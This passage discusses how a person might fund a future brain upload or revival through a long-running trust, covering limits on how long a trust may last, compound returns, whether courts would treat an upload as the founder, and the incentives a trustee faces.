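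English common law traditionally limited private trusts to about 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began, which is far too short. Some American states, including South Dakota, have abolished the limit. A trust of $100,000 that earned 5 per cent a year after inflation would be worth about $12.5 million by 2125. If fees reduced the return to 4 per cent, it would be worth $4.9 million, enough to run an upload for 490 subjective years at $10,000 a year.

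The trustee also has to identify the founder. A court might decide that an upload was a new person, or in Tennessee that it was not a person at all. The founder could avoid some of this argument by directing the trustee to support any upload made from her brain, whether or not it counts as her, and by saying how two such uploads should divide the money. She can do much less to ensure that future courts still enforce trusts for people who no longer work.

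The trustee may be a more immediate problem. Someone who collects a fee every year has little reason to spend the fund on reviving its founder, and the founder cannot object while she is preserved. A large bonus for reviving her would help, but it would also tempt the trustee to try before the technology was ready. It would be safer to let an independent panel decide when to try, and to pay the bonus only after she had been awake for a year and said she was glad to have been revived.
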